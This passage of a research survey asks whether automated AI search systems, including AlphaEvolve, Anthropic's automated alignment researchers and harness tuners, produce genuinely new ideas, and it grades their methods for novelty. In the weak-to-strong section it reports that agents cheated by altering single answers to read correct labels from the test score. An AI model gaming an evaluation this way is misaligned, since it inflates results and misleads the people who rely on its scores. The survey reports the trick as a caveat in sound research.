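Even AlphaEvolve's claim to be first is not quite settled. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits it with the first method of this type for complex numbers. But *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) mentions an earlier announcement of a similar result, which also required complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, who wrote that paper, had already converted AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one that uses only fractions, and their 2026 version also reduces rounding errors. So other mathematicians have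 checked the result and built on it.

AlphaEvolve found a valuable new method, but it's much less clear that it produced a new idea. Epoch AI now lists a 47-multiplication method as an open problem, and warns that more computing power might solve it while "yielding no mathematical insight". The same could be true of AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve worked on a puzzle whose solution is simplest when a certain number is a perfect square. It found the best construction for every perfect square, but in some runs it did so without identifying the principle that made the construction work.

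In the more recent *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), people designed the approach and automated search improved it. Researchers developed an optimisation program that gives an upper limit on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices must grow with their size. AlphaEvolve then modified the program and lowered the limit further. The researchers certified the result by repeating the calculation in exact fractions.

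Outsiders have found it harder to study AlphaEvolve itself than its mathematical results. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, complained in his review that nobody outside Google could then use it. Peran and colleagues point out that its engineering results inside Google still can't be replicated. Plain sampling matched a similar system on many problems, so the language model may contribute more to the results than the evolutionary search does.

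### Searches that didn't learn from human text

Because language models learn from human writing, sceptics suspect that their ideas are always borrowed. AutoML-Zero rediscovered gradient descent without a language model, but gradient descent was already known. Two later projects have a better claim to having produced new ideas.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A learning rule specifies how the agent should change after each experience, and people have nearly always designed these rules by hand. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that learned the rule instead. The agent outputs an action and several predictions, some of which have no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the *meta-network*, takes a record of what happened as input and sets targets for all of these outputs. The researchers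 trained many agents on these targets in a range of games and adjusted the meta-network so that the agents earned more reward.

The resulting rule beat established hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games, and it worked well in games that were not used to develop it. Some of the predictions came to have a use that nobody had specified. They changed sharply just before important events such as a reward.

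On the novelty scale, applied here to learning rules instead of harnesses, these predictions are a good candidate for step 4, a new primitive. They have a distinct function, and new agents can reuse the rule. However, people designed the framework of predictions and targets and fixed the meaning of some predictions in advance. The rule is also hard to audit because it consists of a neural network's weights, which can't be compared line by line with earlier rules.

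The second project used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In work first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for strategic concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity. They kept only concepts that they could use to improve a weaker version of AlphaZero and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

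They then tested the concepts on four leading grandmasters. Each player solved a set of chess positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. With four players and a few dozen positions each, practice could explain part of the improvement. But the result suggests that at least some of the concepts were unfamiliar to experts and that experts could learn them, which is close to the reuse test for a primitive.

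These projects weaken the claim that new ideas must come from human text. In both, the ideas came from trying things and measuring the results, although people supplied the rules of the games and designed the learning system. They are weaker evidence about harness tuning, because AlphaZero played tens of millions of games and a harness tuner can run perhaps a hundred tests. But the tuner's traces also record trial and error. They can contain facts about a model's behaviour that nobody has written down, so the proposer may find material for a new idea in them even if it learned everything else from people.

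### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researcher

Two Anthropic projects are closer to harness tuning because their coding agents propose methods, test them and build on the results. But the agents are searching for ways to train a model, not for ways to improve a harness.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This is a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

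$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained by the method} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for judging which of two chat replies is better, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the models, written the baseline code and given each agent a different, loosely defined direction to explore. A team of agents without these directions did worse.

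The researchers describe five of the methods in enough detail to grade.

| Method | PGR | How it works | Closest precedent | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | 0.93 | Uses the strong model's internal activity to decide which labels to trust, then adjusts the model so that its answers are confident and don't depend on the order of the options | Contrast-consistent search, evolution strategies | 3 |
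| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Estimates when the weak model's labels are wrong, corrects them, retrains and repeats | A 1979 method by Dawid and Skene for combining unreliable observers | 2 |
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Trains on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's own way of grouping them | A measure of the same name from 2024 | 2 or 3 |
| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | Trains first on examples where the weak model is confident, then on everything | Curriculum learning | 2 |
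| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Makes labels less certain for examples the model struggles to learn | Sorting examples by how their errors change in training | 2 |

The first method makes the most interesting connection. A model comparing two replies should prefer the same one whichever comes first. The agent turned this consistency into a score that needs no correct labels, and used it to guide a search over changes to the model's weights. Researchers had used consistency as a training signal before, but here it guides a different kind of search, so step 3 is fair.

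Wen and colleagues single out Overlap Density as an "alien" idea that people wouldn't have considered. But Changho Shin and colleagues had introduced a measure called overlap density in 2024, also for weak-to-strong training, and used it to select data. The agent's formula differs by combining four signals, but the name and the general idea had already been published. A judge who didn't know the 2024 paper might well have put the method at step 4.

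The score of 0.97 also warrants some caution because the agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring on the test data, which favours lucky results. They also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, one agent changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label.

The best method carried over to mathematics and coding problems after its settings were retuned. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect the signal from the larger model was too weak, and haven't ruled out that the method could work there.

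### Twenty-eight researchers and seven failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave similar agents a broader task. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

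Chen and colleagues say they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea but couldn't test or revise it, while the agents could learn from every result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure, while the human researchers submitted about four ideas per failure.

The scoring rule was especially hard on untested ideas. Each failure had several benchmarks, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements on them. If a method closes 40% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and nothing on the third, its score is

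$$\sqrt[3]{0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0} = 0$$

A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. An agent that got a zero could look up which benchmark caused it and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero, so any score above zero was enough for the agents to beat them.

The best human and AI methods for reducing deception were very similar. The target model would correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, but agree that it was Sydney when a prompt included that false claim. Both methods record the model's own answers to neutral questions, then train it to stick to them under pressure. This idea, called consistency training, was already in the literature.

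The agent's refinement was to build pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, which stops it from contradicting everything it reads. The human proposal also included true statements as controls, but not in exact pairs, and it concentrated the training on prompts where the model gave in. Winston's near misses are a precedent for the pairs, as they were for the winning classification harness in Meta-Harness. Both methods seem to belong at step 2, though a generous judge might put the agent's at step 3.

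The winning method for reducing sycophancy first makes a less sycophantic copy of the model by shifting its internal activity away from agreement, a technique called *activation steering*. It then trains the original model to imitate the copy. Researchers already knew both techniques, but creating a better teacher is a new use for steering, so this is a step 3 change.

Restricted searches help separate the two components. The full search closed 26.4% of the gap on sycophancy. When the agents could use only ordinary training on example answers, they closed 4.5%. Allowing them to train the model to imitate a version of itself raised this to 18.7%, and most of the remaining difference probably came from steering. Each figure comes from a single search, so it is only a rough estimate.

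Most of the agents' ideas followed the published literature closely. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic approach from an earlier paper, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. AI judges scored ideas out of 100 for how much they differed from earlier work and how surprising they were. The winning method scored 39 on sycophancy, compared with 36 for the human ideas, and 42 on power seeking, compared with 41.

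However, people didn't need to supply the starting idea. In 30 further runs, agents started from one of the human proposals, and they did about as well as agents in 30 runs that chose their own direction. All the agents could read the same literature survey, which other agents had prepared. So the results didn't depend on the researchers' particular proposals, though they may have depended on human ideas from the literature.

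The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never had access to, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they measure usefulness rather than novelty.

Among the cases so far, this project is the best guide to harness tuning, because the search was similar in size, the scores were noisy and the agents could read the literature. The agents found effective and sometimes clever methods, but none that clearly contains a new primitive.

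### Mathematics and biology in 2026

The most recent claims are about language models solving research problems directly. They are evidence about what ideas a proposer might be able to produce, but they don't test a search over harnesses.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website that tracks the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős left behind. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 68 problems listed as open, with a fixed budget, and it solved two. Even a low success rate on open problems is impressive, but a problem can be listed as open because few people have tried it or because Bloom hasn't come across the solution. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in published papers. Checking a claimed new solution therefore requires searching the literature as well as checking the proof.

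In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warns that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true, if the formal statement matches what the manuscript claims. But it doesn't show whether the proof uses a new technique. Lean would accept a proof that applies a standard method to a neglected case as well as one that introduces an idea other mathematicians will go on to use. To tell them apart, specialists have to compare the main steps with earlier proofs and try the technique on other problems. The manuscripts are too recent for that, so for now they only support the claim that the theorems are new, not the methods.

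In biology, the dispute is over who had the idea. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, the closest precedent was unpublished, so a literature search would not have found it. Only the full record of the prompts, files and conversations can settle whether those findings reached the model during the work that led to Anthropic's claim, and how much of the answer they contained. The same kind of record is needed for a tuned harness if an engineer may have described an unpublished trick in the proposer's instructions.

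## Changing the search to get newer ideas

Most of the searches described so far kept whatever scored best, which favours known techniques that already work. Researchers have tried four changes that could produce more than recombination: rewarding candidates for being different, letting the proposer edit more, replacing or training the models involved, and changing the rules that decide which candidate to improve next. But most of them measured whether scores rose, not whether the ideas were newer.

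Measuring novelty is expensive. Suppose 1.2% of runs end in a novel design, the rate that Li and colleagues found in *Beyond Final Scores*, and a change to the search triples this to 3.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a team needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.012 \times 0.988 + 0.036 \times 0.964\,]}{(0.036 - 0.012)^2} \approx 630$$

runs of each version, and someone has to grade all 1,260 designs. Teams that compare only scores often make do with three runs.

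### Rewarding difference

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps the best candidate of each type instead of only the best overall. People first choose a few features that describe a candidate without measuring its quality, and these features divide the candidates into the cells of a grid. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell, and the search can build on the candidate in any cell.

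For the invented question-answering harness, one feature could be how often the harness searches the documents, and the other whether it tests a reply before counting it as a vote. Suppose the deletion check, added to the starting harness, scores 58% on the questions used in the search. After the first few candidates, the grid looks like this:

| | Counts every reply | Tests each reply first |
| --- | --- | --- |
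| One search | Candidate A, 64% | Deletion check, 58% |
| Two or more searches | Candidate B, 70% | Empty |

The starting harness (62%) held the top-left cell until A replaced it, and C (59%) never entered it. A tuner selecting on score alone would pass over the deletion check, but here it survives because it has no competitor. A later round can repair it or combine it with B to fill the empty cell.

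This depends heavily on the choice of features. If the second feature were the maximum number of model calls per question, A (14 calls) and the deletion check (15) would probably share a cell, and the check would lose to A by six points. To protect the check, the designers had to think of reply testing as a type of harness before the search began, so they had already supplied a good part of the idea. Large grids can also have more cells than a run can fill. Three features with five values each make 125 cells, but a typical Meta-Harness run tests only about 60 harnesses.

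ShinkaEvolve, the code-evolution system from Sakana AI, instead turns away near-duplicates. An embedding model converts each program into a list of numbers, or vector, and the system measures how closely two vectors $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Identical programs get a similarity score of 1. If a new program is very close to one in the archive, a language model judges whether the difference matters, and ShinkaEvolve discards the program untested if it doesn't. This check takes much less compute than a test and would keep a harness tuner from trying many minor variants of Candidate A. But the comparison covers only the archive, so a textbook technique passes if the search hasn't used it yet. ShinkaEvolve reports strong results from as few as 150 samples, which is evidence of efficiency but doesn't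 show that the programs contain new ideas.

Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *CliffSearch*, have a language model judge originality directly. After each test, a reviewer model reads the candidate and its results and decides whether it is correct and whether it is original. In a generation $P$, the candidates that may combine with others to produce the next generation are

$$W = \{\,n \in P : \text{correct}(n) = 1,\ \text{original}(n) = 1,\ s(n) > \text{median}(P)\,\}$$

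where $s(n)$ is the score. A correct but unoriginal candidate can't become a parent in this way, however well it does. A separate agent rewrites it using an idea from a neighbouring field. Another agent repairs candidates that are wrong or score badly. Under this rule, Candidate B would fail despite its 70%, because rewording a query is a standard trick. A harness tuner that adopted the rule would have to give up some easy gains.

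Mroueh and colleagues used CliffSearch to redesign *hyper-connections*, which mix parallel streams of information inside a language model. A run with eight candidates per generation and three rounds of evolution cost less than $10 in model calls, though the tests took most of the computing time. One run produced two designs, one based on rotations and the other on hyperbolic geometry, and then combined them. The researchers count this recombination among their most important discoveries. Both kinds of geometry are long established, so the hybrid is probably a step 3 change, although using them in hyper-connections may well be new.

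The originality rule depends on the reviewer recognizing old ideas. In one of the runs, Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote and reviewed the candidates, so the reviewer had the same gaps in its knowledge of earlier work as the writer. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), which describes Google's system for generating scientific hypotheses, reports a test in which a model rated the novelty of ideas that it could have found on the web. The average rating was 6.14 ("very likely novel") without web search and 2.38 ("trivially modified") with it. A reviewer that can't search the literature will probably let a lot of old ideas through.

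Asking for novelty doesn't reliably produce it either. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used AI systems to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science. Each attempt started from five related papers, and every system's prompt asked for something novel. They measured the distance between texts as one minus the similarity defined above. For comparison, they used later human papers that cited at least one of the five (first column) and human papers from the same area (second column).

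| Source of ideas | Distance from the starting papers | Distance from other ideas in the area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single prompt | 0.265 | 0.546 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.313 | 0.570 |
| AI Scientist | 0.320 | 0.548 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.328 | 0.563 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.382 | 0.541 |
| People | 0.410 | 0.599 |

Agent Laboratory's prompt demanded novelty most strongly, asking for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Its ideas moved furthest from the starting papers but were also the most similar to one another. The model seems to have responded to the demand by moving in much the same direction each time, though the systems also differ in other ways.

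These distances measure how much ideas differ, which isn't quite the same as how original they are. Language models write in a more uniform style than thousands of scientists do, so their ideas may look more alike than they are. A later paper can also cite one of the five in passing and be about something else, which would exaggerate how far people moved.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li and colleagues) cites a second study with a similar result, *Heuresis* (Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), which compared search strategies for AI research agents on quality, diversity and novelty. According to *Beyond Final Scores*, original ideas stayed rare even when the search explicitly targeted diversity and novelty. Neither study is about harness code, but both looked at more than scores, and they give good reason to doubt that a novelty bonus alone would get a tuner to step 4, a new primitive.

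### Letting the proposer edit more

A search over a closed menu cannot add new primitives, so the obvious remedy is to let the proposer write code. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) compared the two options on the autoresearch task, in which an agent improves the program that trains a small language model. In the closed version, a search could change only 14 settings, such as the number of layers and several learning rates, while in the open version the agent could rewrite anything in the training file. Each method ran three times, and each run had 24 hours of training on one graphics processor, with five minutes per test.

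The score is the average number of bits the trained model uses to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The starting program scored about 0.991.

| Search | What it could change | Bits per byte |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
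| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

CMA-ES and TPE are standard optimisers that build a statistical picture of which settings work and know nothing about neural networks.

Being able to edit code helped Qwen3.5-27B a lot. When limited to the fixed list, it made small changes close to the starting values and did worse than random choice. But this freedom helps only a capable proposer. The 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 gained nothing from it, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to write working code in 87% to 94% of its attempts.

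TPE did as well as the best code-editing agent, as the 0.0002 gap between them is far smaller than the variation between runs. TPE can only adjust parameters, which is step 1 of the novelty scale. So an agent could rewrite half the program and match TPE without the new code adding anything beyond what tuning the old settings would. In harness tuning too, running an ordinary optimiser with the same budget would be a good way to check whether retuning explains a gain.

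Centaur, the hybrid in the bottom row, lets a language model replace about 30% of CMA-ES's proposals. In one case the model changed a batch size from 61 to 64, because graphics processors handle powers of two well, and switched every layer to a type of attention that needs less memory. Engineers know both tricks, but CMA-ES has no information about why they work. Giving the model more control worsened the results. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote 80% of the proposals, the score was 0.9902, barely better than the starting program's.

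Ferreira and colleagues suggest pairing CMA-ES with an agent that edits code, so that the agent could add new settings for the optimiser to tune. This pairing would also suit harness tuning, and *MadEvolve* does something similar when it tunes each candidate's numbers before scoring it. The experiments by Ferreira and colleagues measured scores, memory failures and how widely each method varied the settings, but not whether the edited code contained new ideas.

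### Changing the proposer or training the models

*Evo-Bench* compares nine models as proposers. Each started from a harness with little more than a command line and could test up to 20 revisions on 160 tasks. Each model's final harness then ran on 448 held-out tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model inside it.

The starting harness scored 29.7. Gemma 4 31B raised the score by 6.2 points and GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 16.6, which brought it close to the 47.5 scored by a set of hand-built harnesses. Each proposer had only one run, so GPT-5.6 Sol's half-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 means little, but the gap between the top and bottom models is probably real. GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost more than $500 in model calls, while GLM-5.2 came within three points of its score for less than $40.

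These scores don't measure novelty, but a case study describes the harness that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. The model added tools for searching the web and fetching pages, and a filter that removes scripts and styling from those pages. When a change helped one type of task but hurt another, it gave each type its own instructions instead of finding a mechanism that worked for both. All of these are step 2 changes. Most of the overall gain came from search tasks, where the starting harness had no search tool and the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5. On general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness beat the hand-built one by 59.4% to 56.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 64.

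A stronger proposer might know more published techniques, make fewer programming mistakes or have better ideas of its own, and scores alone can't distinguish between these. Two results hint that originality doesn't rise with general ability. GPT-5.4, probably the strongest of the five models that Tang and Yang tested, produced the ideas closest to the starting papers and to one another. In *Beyond Final Scores*, none of the three novel solutions came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which had the two highest scores when each model's best attempts counted. But the second result could be chance, because if all seven models were equally likely to produce each novel solution, these two would produce none of the three with probability $(5/7)^3 \approx 0.36$.

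The model inside the harness also matters. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessDev*, tested whether models can build a working harness and then improve it. The generated harnesses trailed mature hand-built ones on coding and on search and research, but matched or beat them on writing and machine-learning experiments. Later improvements were unstable, carried over only partly to held-out tasks and depended strongly on which model ran inside the harness. In *Evo-Bench*, Qwen3.7-Max's harness with GLM-5.2 inside raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but cut the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9. A comparison of proposers that uses only one inner model may therefore partly measure how well each proposer's harness happens to suit that model.

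SIA, by Hebbar and colleagues, goes further and updates a model's weights as well as its harness. To find out what the joint update adds, a team needs scores for all four combinations of old and new. With invented numbers:

| | Old weights | New weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old harness | 60 | 68 |
| New harness | 66 | 75 |

Here the new harness alone adds 6 points and the new weights alone add 8, so together they should raise the score from 60 to 74 if their effects add up. The combined score is 75, so only 1 point comes from combining them. Someone who saw only the rise from 60 to 75 might credit the harness search with all 15 points. Even the full table would measure only performance. A component that works only with the new weights may also be useless to anyone who runs a different model.

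Training the proposer is more promising for new ideas, because it changes which programs the search is likely to write. For the component that needs 12 correct choices with no partial credit, a proposer that gets each choice right 70% of the time writes the whole component in 1.4% of attempts. At 80%, it succeeds in 6.9%, about five times as often. TTT-Discover, a system for mathematical and scientific problems, trains its model during the search. However, training on high-scoring candidates can make the model produce similar ones and make an unusual component less likely. Training also requires access to the weights, which the companies behind most of the strongest proposers don't release.

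### Changing the search procedure

Gupta and colleagues built the 30 search strategies they compared by starting with a greedy rule that always modifies the best program so far, then adding features one at a time from two published systems. The first system, OpenEvolve, is an open implementation in the style of AlphaEvolve. It uses MAP-Elites to vary the extra programs it puts in the prompt and runs several populations in parallel. The second is TTT-Discover, which they used without its training. Its rules treat the search as a tree and give a bonus to branches that have had few tries.

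No strategy was reliably best across the 12 combinations of model and problem. Versions with most of OpenEvolve's features generally ranked below simpler ones, such as the greedy rule with an occasional random choice from all earlier programs. Keeping a larger set of top programs brought no significant gain by itself. Some strategies did very well on particular problems, but testing 30 strategies on 12 combinations makes about 360 comparisons, and around 18 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Gupta and colleagues treat the individual results as exploratory and apply a stricter test to their overall claims.

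Gupta and colleagues found that stopping weak runs early did better than committing to one randomly chosen strategy. But early stopping could work against new ideas, because a run still developing an unfinished component, such as the deletion check, would be among the first stopped. They measured only scores, so their results can't show whether this happened.

*FML-bench* (2026), a study of research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, offers a plausible reason why no single search rule always works best. Greedy search tended to do better when there were many improvements to find, and broader search when there were few. Results from an agent that switched between the two supported this explanation. The study also found no significant link between how much the solutions within a run differed and the final score. Rewarding diversity may therefore produce more varied harnesses, but not necessarily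 better ones.

A simpler option is to reserve some tests for risky ideas. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that avoided risks after failures. The paper recommends that every $k$-th proposal introduce a mechanism the agent hasn't tried, however likely the agent thinks it is to work. With $k = 5$, 12 tests in a run of 60 would go to new mechanisms. The recommendation is based on a single run and hasn't been tested.

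Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tried to make an agent work like a researcher. Before each change, the agent had to state a hypothesis and predict the resulting score. It then wrote the code, ran the test and compared the result with its prediction. When progress stalled, a second agent took over without seeing the history of past experiments. It was given an assumption to question and an idea from an unrelated field, such as how architects design buildings to survive the loss of one support.

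The task was to find the short DNA patterns that certain proteins attach to. The agent wrote an algorithm called DALE. Given a real binding site and a shuffled sequence, DALE ranked the real site higher 84.2% of the time on average, compared with 80.3% for STREME, a standard tool. DALE also ran 11 times as fast as STREME.

Smith then ran a preregistered experiment to test whether the scientific method was responsible for the results. Seven of ten versions of the loop failed to beat independent samples from the same model. The full version did worse than those samples and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version left out the scientific method and gave the model only the problem, the interface and the previous attempt. On held-out data, the best program from a loop and the best single sample differed by less than 0.002.

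Smith concludes that automated research of this kind amounts to "sampling, selection, and remixing", and that agents don't reason their way past what they learned in training. The experiment is strong evidence that the extra steps didn't raise scores, at least on this one problem. The scores can't establish the claim about training, because two programs can score equally well while using different ideas. Smith says that some of DALE's strategies, including its use of two separate criteria to pick starting patterns, appear in no existing tool. The extra steps also changed which kinds of program the agent wrote. Finding out whether those steps led to any new ideas would require comparing the code from the loops with the code from the single samples.
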